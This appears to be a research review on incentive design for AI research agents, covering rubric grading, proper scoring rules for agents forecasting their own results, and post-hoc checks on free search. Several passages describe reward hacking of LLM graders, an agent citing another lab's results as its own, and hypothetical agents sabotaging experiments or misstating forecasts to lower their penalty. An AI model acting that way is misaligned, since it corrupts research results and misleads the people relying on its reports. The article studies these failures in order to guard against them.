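The labs have reported several disappointing results. One lab put a numerical prediction in its proposal and later reported that its measurement didn't match. Another reported that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias had worked. In a separate test, Asaria and colleagues asked one group for proofs, short enough to check by hand, of tighter bounds on a Ramsey number. The number is the smallest party size that guarantees either five guests who all know each other or five who are all strangers. The group found no such proof, reported the failure, and described where each technique had stalled.

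Supporters of result-blind rewards would hope to see cases like these, but the city has no comparison group of labs that lose credit when their ideas fail, so the same agents might have been just as candid under another reward. At least one report has also been false. An agent in a funded project looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited its numbers. A positive result would have earned the agent no extra credit, so the reward doesn't explain the error.

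The city's main finding so far shows how funding for tests can work in practice. The mayor asked for improvements in the initial training of language models, and several labs chose to study "growth", which means building a large model out of a smaller trained one. An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether the compute used to train the small model should count. A lab uninvolved in that work won a grant to rebuild the experiment with this compute included, and found that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, so the mayor has opened another call to settle it. The papers have had no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with simpler ways of organising the same agents on the same budget.

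### Too many proposals, and the return of the result

One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. Human scientists limit their applications because each one takes a long time to write, but an agent can write one with very little effort. Asaria and colleagues call the problem "proposal inflation" and list three possible remedies but have not chosen among them: charging for applications, capping the number per lab, and sorting proposals quickly before the full review.

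A human funder already uses the third. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the la Caixa foundation has a language model score incoming proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. If both experts agree that a proposal is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This has reduced the number of reviews only slightly. The method would also be hard to use with agents that can submit thousands of proposals, because humans have to confirm every rejection.

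Research City keeps a record of each principal investigator's projects and bases reputation on their success. If the judges can see that record, a positive result makes later grants more likely. The weight d is still zero within each project but not across a series of them, so an agent that plans ahead again has a reason to exaggerate. The city's designers can hide reputations from the judges, or hold a lottery among the proposals close to the funding line so that a small advantage in reputation matters less. They could also count a well-executed null result as a success. Asaria and colleagues treat all of these as open design choices.

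### Training a model to write better plans

Research City uses rewards to allocate compute, while Goel and colleagues use them to train a model that only writes plans. Their machine learning data came from 6,872 papers accepted at two leading conferences. They built similar datasets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields. For each paper, one language model drafted up to three research goals with 15 requirements each, and a second model selected the best goal and its ten best requirements.

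The instructions ruled out requirements that named specific outcome numbers, since no planner could predict them. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools, and one of its requirements was that the method compare successive versions to decide when to stop revising. Results could still influence the rubrics indirectly, because the requirements come from published work. If conferences favour positive results, the rubrics will favour the kinds of design that produced them.

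In training, the model writes eight plans for the same goal, and the grader scores each one:

reward = requirements met ÷ 10 − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets seven requirements earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The training algorithm then favours plans that score above the average of the eight.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training, with three experts on each goal. On average, they rated the earlier plans 7.3 out of 10 and the later ones 7.9. They judged the trained model's plan sounder in 73% of comparisons and expected it to lead to better outcomes in 73%, but they found it clearer to carry out in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. Some of what the model learned seems to apply across fields. Three frontier models scored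 the version trained on medical papers 15% higher than the original model on machine learning goals.

Goel and colleagues took several precautions against training the model to raise its scores without improving its plans. They had the grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, which made it stricter and brought its scores closer to those of a stronger model. They also had that stronger model grade plans throughout training, without using its scores as a reward. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the stronger model's scores stopped keeping up and the plans were filling with superfluous detail, so the researchers used the version from step 100. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while the stronger model rated them as less and less so. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that the stronger model was right. A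 developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger grader to use, so human experts would have to check the training grader's scores.

### When the grader becomes the target

If results carry no weight in the reward, the agent no longer gains from a false finding. Its reward then depends entirely on the grader's view of the plan, so it gains from anything that makes the plan look better to the grader.

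Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PaperGym* that a model can raise its reward by paraphrasing the research goal, because some of the grading requirements can be inferred from the goal alone. They asked a language model to identify such requirements in existing datasets, and in Goel and colleagues' data the share was 31% for machine learning and 34% for preprints. Some of this overlap is intentional, since a good plan should respect the constraints stated in the goal, and Goel and colleagues' grader also checks whether the plan explains how it will do so. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by taking each question from a paper's goal and background and the requirements from its method and experiments. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a later project that also trains on proposals, instructs its grader not to accept a plan's mere claim that it meets a requirement.

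Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such exploitation. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

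They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model family Goel and colleagues used as their grader, though not in training. In 37% of its judgments on medical answers and 31% on scientific ones, it credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. These rates help explain why Goel and colleagues needed a second grader, though their stricter instructions may have made such judgments less frequent.

A more accurate grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 86% of medical questions, but without the criteria the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much harder to list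 all the ways an answer can go wrong. Training could likewise lead a model to keep adding controls to research plans, whether or not the study needs them. Goel and colleagues' experts did prefer the trained model's plans overall, so a length limit and early stopping can preserve a real improvement.

Graders can also fail in ways nobody anticipated. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trained a model to generate research ideas, found many forms of exploitation. In one, the judge compared its own idea with the reference abstract, found a close match and awarded full marks.

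### How well language models judge proposals

Language models approve too many flawed proposals even without training pressure. To build *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely on soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the claims, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, without the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones, which 12 language models had to tell apart.

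The reviewers had seen the full papers, so the results may have influenced their scores. To check for this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The table gives the average across the 12 models.

| Instructions to the model | Labels from | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Conference reviewers | 74% | 92% |
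| Strict | Conference reviewers | 20% | 36% |
| Standard | Experts who saw only the plan | 65% | 91% |
| Strict | Experts who saw only the plan | 15% | 33% |

The strict instructions, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, mostly replaced wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections. GPT-5.4, the most discerning model under the standard instructions, approved 35% of the unsound proposals and 75% of the sound ones. Under the strict instructions it rejected everything. It could recognise gross errors, however. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models were therefore missing subtler flaws. They all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the benchmark covers only machine learning.

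This leniency is especially harmful when there are many weak proposals. Suppose agents submit 1,000 proposals and 100 are sound. At the average approval rates under standard instructions, a judge would approve 92 of the sound proposals and 666 of the others, so 88% of the approved proposals would be unsound.

However, Research City ranks proposals against each other for a fixed budget, and Goel and colleagues' training algorithm compares eight plans for the same goal, so neither depends on simple approval. A judge who is equally generous to every proposal can still put them in the right order. *IdeaScientist* (2026) offers some evidence that models can do this. Two experts scored 50 AI-generated proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three best language-model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. These results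 are slightly less impressive than they look, because averaging removes some of the noise in the experts' scores. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as much as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

Other evidence suggests that a proposal's text leaves out much of what matters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a small blind test in which a language model compared two revisions of the same idea, one that researchers had actually carried out and one that an AI had quickly written. Across 26 pairs, the model chose the researchers' version overall by only 13 to 10. It rated the untested AI version as more feasible by 16 to 8, although that difference could be due to chance.

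Human experts also have trouble judging research ideas before they are carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or a language model, and the researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Before the work began, expert reviewers had given the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6, so a funder who paid at approval would have favoured the AI ideas. Reviewers of the finished projects, who did not know where the ideas came from, gave the AI ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. This final difference was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

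Supporters of result-blind rewards can reply that some of this drop shouldn't affect pay. The reviewers of the finished projects scored how well each method had worked, and a well-designed study of a method that fails should still earn full pay. But those reviewers also noticed weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed. A funder could catch such problems by holding back part of the payment until someone had inspected the code and procedures without seeing the outcome. Si and colleagues' reviewers saw the procedures and outcomes together, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the drop came from problems that such an inspection would have caught.

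## The view that agents should be paid for accurate predictions of their own results

A result-blind reward can't teach an agent which hypotheses are likely to be true, because it never uses the results. Supporters of prediction rewards would use the results without favouring positive ones. Before each experiment, the agent states the probability of a positive result, and its reward depends on how close that forecast is to the outcome. An agent that gave a 20% chance and got a null result earns as much as one that gave 80% and got a positive result.

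The agent also gets feedback on its judgement after every experiment, whether or not the idea worked. If its forecasts become reliable, a developer can use them to decide which experiments to give compute to and which results are surprising enough to repeat. The agent still has to commit to its forecast before running the experiment, because otherwise it could secretly get the result first and present it as a prediction.

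### Why honest forecasts earn the best score

The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the Brier score. If the agent says that the probability of a positive result is p, then

penalty = (p − y)²

where y is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a null one. Lower is better, and a developer who needs a reward to maximise can use 1 minus the penalty.

Suppose an agent believes that an experiment has a 70% chance of a positive result. If it says 0.7, its penalty will be 0.09 for a positive result and 0.49 for a null one, so it expects a penalty of

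0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If it says 1.0 to sound confident, it expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If it hedges by saying 0.5, its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. In general, an agent that believes q and says p expects a penalty of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The agent can't change the first part, which depends only on how uncertain the experiment is. The second part is zero if the agent says what it believes and positive if it says anything else. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this strictly proper, because only the honest forecast gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and y instead of its square, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1.0, so it would exaggerate.

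An agent needs both calibration and discrimination to get a low Brier score. It is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the experiments that succeed than to those that fail. An agent whose experiments succeed 30% of the time could predict 0.3 every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the developer would learn nothing about which experiments to run. For this reason, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against judging agents by calibration alone.

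They also extend proper scoring to agents that revise their forecast at every step of a task. Their analysis shows a problem with counting a run as a failure when it uses up its budget before finishing. The agent then scores best by forecasting its chance of succeeding within the budget, which may be much lower than the chance that the idea works.

### Choosing experiments with obvious results

An agent that picks its own experiments can lower the first part of the penalty, q(1 − q), by picking ones with obvious results. This part is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99. An agent could therefore get a nearly perfect score by repeatedly confirming that a classifier trained on random labels does worse than one trained on correct labels.

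Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a version of this for human forecasters. Someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) who wants to keep it low should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. An agent with an average penalty of 0.09, for example, should refuse any experiment with between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, though those experiments would teach a researcher the most.

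Adding a bonus for success doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to answer questions and state their confidence, using a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. It raises the worry that a model might deliberately give wrong answers because it could predict those failures perfectly. But if the two parts have equal weight, an honest model whose answer has probability q of being right expects a reward of q − q(1 − q), or q², so it does best with the answer most likely to be right. A developer wants this from a model that answers questions. For a research agent choosing what to test, though, the expected reward is 0.98 for a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be true and 0.25 for one that is 50% likely, which brings back the preference for safe positive results.

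### Scoring against an outside forecaster

A better repair is to compare the agent with an outside forecaster, such as another model, who sees only the plan. The agent's reward is the outsider's penalty minus its own. If the agent believes q and says so, and the outsider says r, the agent's expected gain is

[q(1 − q) + (r − q)²] − q(1 − q) = (r − q)².

The experiment's uncertainty cancels out, and the agent gains only where it has information that the outsider lacks. Reporting its true prediction is still the agent's best strategy, as long as it can't influence the outsider's forecast.

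| Experiment | Agent's belief | Outside forecast | Agent's expected penalty | Expected gain over the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects success | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Nobody can tell | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The agent sees why it should work | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The agent sees why it should fail | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Of the four experiments, the obvious one is the most attractive under the plain Brier score. If the agent is instead scored relative to an outside forecaster, the obvious experiment earns nothing, and the best choice is the one where the agent expects a null result and the outsider doesn't.

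Human forecasting already uses scores like this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a Brier score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, and a "peer score" from the forecasting site Metaculus that compares each forecast with everyone else's.

If the developer averages the gains, a good forecaster still has a reason to skip questions on which it agrees with the outsider, because a gain of zero lowers its average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that adding up the gains avoids this. But an agent that can run thousands of experiments with few resources could accumulate many tiny gains. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 where the outsider assigns 0.97, it expects a gain of only 0.0004, yet 400 such experiments earn as much as one real insight from the third row of the table. The developer would have to deduct something from the reward for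 each experiment.

Using several outside forecasters creates another loophole. Suppose there are two, and one says 0.2 and the other 0.8. Their average penalty is 0.34 whatever happens, while an agent that sees both forecasts and says 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25. The agent gains 0.09 without knowing anything about the experiment. The developer can close this loophole by combining the outside forecasts into one before scoring.

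The hardest problem is that an agent competing with a reader of its plan gains by leaving information out. Human forecasters have the same incentive. Nine of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, according to Sempere and Lawsen, and one top forecaster reported commenting less after realising that it was better not to share. A detailed template for the plan, like the one Vaccaro proposes, would make it harder for an agent to withhold information.

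### Steering the result towards the forecast

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A research agent that runs its own experiments violates this assumption because it can affect their results.

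If an agent forecasts a positive result with probability 0.8, a positive result brings a penalty of 0.04 and a null result one of 0.64. If the experiment then comes out null, the agent gains 0.60 by reporting a positive result instead. Before the forecast, the reward was the same for either result, but it no longer is. The agent might not have to invent data. In a case like Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, choosing a specification that gives a positive result would be enough.

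An agent that plans ahead can reduce its penalty further by influencing the result. If it believes that a new training method has a 70% chance of working, an honest forecast carries an average penalty of 0.21. It could instead predict failure with certainty, set a bad learning rate so that the method fails, and receive no penalty. Most experiments are easier to make fail than to make succeed, so this strategy would tend to produce false null results. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the corporate equivalent, in which an internal prediction market on whether a product will launch gives employees a reason to sabotage the product.

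An outside forecaster only partly helps. The agent's gain from changing a null result to a positive one becomes 2(p − r), twice the difference between the two forecasts. This gain is zero when the forecasts agree, so the agent has no reason to fake a result that was obvious in advance. But the incentive is strongest where the forecasts differ most, and those are the experiments the reward is supposed to encourage. In the sabotage example, if the outsider forecasts 0.7, the agent earns 0.49, more than it would from any honest forecast in the table.

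Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events through their predictions, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a forecast has only limited influence on a yes-or-no outcome, some rules make the forecast with the highest expected score as close to accurate as desired. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. Even the yes-or-no result doesn't cover an agent that controls the whole experiment, because that agent has much more than limited influence on the outcome.

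The more direct solution is to give the experiment to a separate executor, which could be another agent or a program. The executor runs the frozen plan and reports the result without seeing the forecast, and its reward depends on following the plan. The forecast can then affect the result only through the plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The proposing agent can still write a flaw into the plan, but it gains from this only if the outside forecaster misses the flaw, because otherwise the two forecasts agree and the agent gains nothing.

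Separation still leaves a problem if the developer uses the forecasts to decide what to run. Suppose an agent believes that experiment A has a 60% chance of success and experiment B a 10% chance, and the developer will run whichever has the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, A runs and it expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. If it says 5% for A and 10% for B, B runs and it expects a penalty of 0.09. Nobody finds out that it lied about A, because A never runs. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail when forecasts influence which condition people observe. To reduce this problem, a developer could have one agent forecast and another choose, or could sometimes pick experiments at random.

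### The Little Scientist

These arguments assume that an agent can learn to predict its results. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested an agent that had to make such predictions but received no reward for getting them right. The agent used the language model GLM-4.7 to write programs that find short patterns in DNA where proteins called transcription factors bind. In each round, it wrote down a hypothesis and an expected score range, changed the program, and ran a quick test. After a full evaluation, it had to reconcile its prediction with the actual score before forming a new hypothesis in the next round. When it stopped making progress, a second agent tried to reframe the problem using an idea from another discipline.

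The system produced a program that scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803, and the new program ran 11 times as fast. Smith then preregistered a study of which parts of the method were responsible for this result. The study eventually tested ten versions of the method, including four added after it began, with ten runs each. Some versions removed one part, such as the predictions or the reconciliation step, while others stripped the method down or changed its format. For comparison, Smith sampled programs from the same model in independent single attempts and calculated the expected best score among 15 attempts.

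| Version | Average score after 15 rounds | Results inside the predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | No predictions |
| No reconciliation of predictions with results | 0.854 | 32% |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 | 61% |
| Best of 15 independent samples | 0.846 | No predictions |
| No predictions or list of obstacles | 0.843 | No predictions |
| Overall score as the only feedback | 0.832 | 59% |
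| Full method with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 | 56% |
| Full method | 0.794 | 49% |

The table leaves out three versions that made no predictions. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat repeated sampling from a matching prompt. The full method did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal prompt was the only version that clearly beat both sets of samples. It gave the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. Its advantage disappeared on a separate benchmark, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best single sample scored 0.876.

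The agent's predictions were poor. Results fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and this rate didn't improve during a run. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so no particular hit rate would count as well calibrated. But in four of the five versions, most misses fell below the range, which shows the agent was too optimistic.

The version without predictions scored 0.049 higher than the full method, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063, so this doesn't show that predictions hurt. That version also dropped the list of obstacles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictions. The reconciliation step may have taught the agent something, since the version without it had by far the lowest hit rate, but the step didn't lead to better programs.

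### Whether rewarding predictions creates a second target

Smith argues that scoring the predictions from outside would probably not help either, because it would create "a second optimized proxy" with no guaranteed connection to the quality of the program. The first proxy was the agent's score on the 15 synthetic datasets used for development. In one of Smith's runs, the agent kept raising that score, eventually to a seemingly impossible 1.019, while its programs' score on the separate benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

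Rewarding forecasts with the plain Brier score could fail in the same way. An agent that edits a comment in its code and predicts no change in its results will be exactly right and contribute nothing. Scoring the agent against an outside forecaster removes that reward, because the outsider would also predict no change. But it doesn't make accurate forecasts lead to better programs, so the objection holds for a task like Smith's, where the product is a program. The objection is weaker when the research aims to find out whether a hypothesis is true, because an agent that can reliably predict which treatments will work before anyone else can has learned much of what the research was for.

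The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because GLM-4.7's weights never changed and the agent earned no reward for accurate predictions. It only saw a record of its past predictions and an instruction to learn from them. Smith concludes that better predictions would require more than that, and supporters of rewarding accurate predictions would answer that the missing element was a reward.

### Whether an agent's explanations help to predict results

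A developer might prefer to reward the agent's reasons instead of its numerical predictions, on the theory that an agent that understands an experiment can explain what will happen. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested whether such explanations contain useful information. They planned 336 experiments, each changing one thing about a machine learning model, such as its input features or the length of training. Of these, 120 took place in a controlled environment, 72 involved predicting how molecules would behave in toxicity tests, and 144 used data tables from the public repository OpenML.

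For each experiment, a language model forecast how much the change would help or hurt. It was given a plain description of the experiment, the description plus the agent's explanation, or the description plus an explanation written for a different experiment. Everything else stayed the same, so any improvement in the forecast had to come from the explanation. The researchers froze the forecasts before anyone saw the results.

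The explanations brought no confirmed improvement over the plain description. In the toxicity experiments, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The explanations did make the model more consistent. When it made the same forecast twice, its two answers were 64.5% closer together with the right explanation and 59.1% closer with the borrowed one. A developer would be wrong to take this agreement as a sign of insight. In the controlled experiments, the explanations made the forecast ranges significantly worse, because they became much wider without capturing many more of the results.

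The forecasts were also biased and overconfident. In the controlled experiments, the agents' explanations predicted a direction 111 times, and 109 of those predictions were for an improvement. The 111 predictions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement. On the OpenML tasks, ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained only 46% to 54%.

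Ning and colleagues included a positive control, a test with a known effect, to check that their method could detect one. In 40 further tasks, a researcher wrote a note revealing whether the underlying pattern was linear, which largely determines whether the planned change would help. This note reduced the forecaster's average error from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8, so the forecaster could use a good explanation when it got one. With a false note, the error rose to 8.2 points.

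The study has some weaknesses as a test of the agents' reasoning. In the toxicity and OpenML experiments, the borrowed explanation came from the same change to the same task with a different random seed, so it may have been almost as relevant as the right one. More than half of the structured OpenML explanations also reached the forecaster empty because the extraction software found nothing usable. But accuracy still didn't improve detectably when another model received all 144 notes in full. Until explanations are shown to improve accuracy, a reward should depend on the forecast itself and on whether it beats a simple rule such as "always predict an improvement".

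### Training models on their forecasts

Language models that haven't been trained to predict experimental results have a mixed record at it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which worked better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, such as o3, did no better than random guessing. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and their accuracy was about 20% regardless of how confident they were. Human experts were better at judging when they would be right. Their accuracy was about 80% on experiments they considered predictable and about 5% on those they considered unpredictable.

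In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that training small models on past comparisons made them as good as frontier models or better at choosing between ideas. They suggest using such models to reward research agents but haven't tested this. A choice between two ideas doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are accurate. To make probabilities more accurate, researchers have trained models with proper scoring rules.

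Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events. With the Brier score as the reward, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057 on new questions. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, it fell to 0.043. The model got only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. After training with the Brier score, it gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't 75% of the time, up from 72%.

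*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with scientific experiments. Its benchmark uses published data on how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. In each of 96,000 cases, a model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 related results, then gives the probability that a further experiment supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a model that always gives a probability of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

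Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did not significantly beat that score. They gave true hypotheses a higher probability than false ones about 75% of the time, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller model with proper scoring rules. Its best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and gave the true hypothesis the higher probability in 82% of pairs. When the models chose which experiment to run next, the trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model.

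This improvement in judgement was specific to the field, however. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it remained well calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. It had learned how confident to be in general, but not the biology needed to rank hypotheses in the new field. Developers can also fix calibration without training, by comparing a model's probabilities with known results and adjusting them. The case for rewarding agents for accurate forecasts therefore depends mostly on whether the reward makes them better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

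In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on Smith's worry about a second target. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how fast a program would run on a graphics processor compared with a reference version. The programs used for training came from the model's own searches, so this was close to training an agent on its own experiments. One reward counted only whether the model named the right speed range, and another added a Brier score for its probabilities.

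Adding the Brier score cut the calibration error from 0.441 to 0.335, a much larger drop than the simpler reward produced, but the average error in the predicted speed grew by about 20%. When the researchers used the forecasts to decide which programs to test, the best program they found was slightly faster than the best one found with the untrained model, but the difference was well within the variation between repeated runs. Better probabilities did not reliably lead to better choices here, which is partly what Smith predicted. In the biology experiments, they came with much better choices.

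Xu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that training on single outcomes may also teach a model to keep predicting the average success rate, or to produce reasoning that rationalises whatever happened.

A model may also predict better without any training if its prompt includes enough records of relevant experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of machine learning experiments and had a model predict the effects of untested changes. Across five research settings, the correlation between the model's ranking and the true one averaged 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with records from the same setting in the prompt. On one task, the records helped far more than having the model reason for longer. Smith's agent did not get better at predicting when it read its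 own history, but its notes covered only its last ten hypotheses, whereas most of these prompts contained hundreds of measured results.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer to having agents predict their own results, though not in research. It used proper scoring rules to train models to forecast whether an agent would complete tasks in text games and a simulated online shop. In the shop, the forecasts ranked successes above failures 83% to 88% of the time, depending on the scoring rule. Researchers chose the tasks in these training projects, so the models could not improve their scores by picking easy ones. A research agent that proposes its own experiments could do this, and it remains untested whether the outside forecaster and the separate executor would prevent it.

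## The view that agents should search freely and be checked afterwards

The first three views require an agent to commit to something before it runs an experiment, when it knows least about the problem. People who favour free search object that such a commitment can rule out the agent's best idea, which often comes only after several others have failed. In Smith's experiments on DNA patterns, for example, the agent did best with a minimal prompt and no request for predictions. A developer could instead let the agent try anything, keep a complete log, and afterwards measure how much the search exaggerated the result.

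The argument relies on the fact that a developer can reset an agent to its starting state and run it again on other data. Scientists can't forget a dataset and analyse it afresh, so human science has to restrict the search in advance. Checking afterwards also suits the way people already work, since researchers don't typically specify the whole analysis in advance for a coding agent, which writes and runs its own code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly used such agents.

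### Testing the winner on new data

The simplest check is to test the agent's final choice on data it has never seen. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, did this with the task of combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into a better forecast. A simple average is hard to beat. An earlier study had proposed dropping some forecasters and pulling the weights of the rest towards equality, but left open how to choose the method's two settings in real time. Shin asked an agent to find a rule for choosing these settings.

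The agent could edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total. Shin then assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and used them once to score each search's final method. The table shows the typical forecast error relative to the simple average, so lower is better.

| Method | Data used in the search | New data |
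|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best method from the earlier study | 0.916 | 0.974 |
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

The gains from all three searches were inflated. The second search's improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. The third search's method had looked better than the first's, but it turned out to be worse than the simple average.

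The log supports the case for free search. Shin's instructions told the agent not to combine the method with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. The third search stayed closest to the original question. The second went beyond adjusting the two settings and built a different kind of combination, based on rankings. A plan limited to the settings would have excluded the method that did best. However, three searches are very few, and with only 36 new quarters of data, even the best result was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about the later years in training, even if the agent's files did not include that data.

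Testing only the final result may also come too late if each step builds on the last. Guo points out that each change an agent adopts becomes the starting point for later proposals. Guo simulated 5,000 searches in which some changes helped in the development setting but did harm in a second setting. When changes had to pass a test only in the development setting, an average of 62% of those adopted were false improvements. When changes had to pass in both settings before being adopted, the searches adopted no false improvements, but the share of genuine improvements adopted fell from 46% to 25%.

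### Replaying the agent

Often no new data are available, and setting aside part of the existing data leaves less for the search. Reading the report more carefully doesn't help much either. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, then had them analyse the same data. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions, yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Most of the individual analyses were defensible, and the bias came from which analyses the agents explored and reported.

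Gunsilius and colleagues measure this selection by replaying the agent. Suppose an agent analyses a trial of a job programme with 2,000 participants and reports that the programme raised earnings among parents, with a p-value of 0.02. The researcher wants to know whether the agent would have reported the same analysis if the result had looked less impressive.

The agent hands over its analysis as a program. The researcher draws many random subsamples of, say, 200 participants and runs the program on each, which is quick because it involves no language model. Subsamples with a p-value of 0.02 or less go into a favourable group, and the rest into an unfavourable group. The researcher then gives subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run. Each copy does its own search and commits to an analysis before it sees a description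 of the original one. It then judges whether the two analyses test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model.

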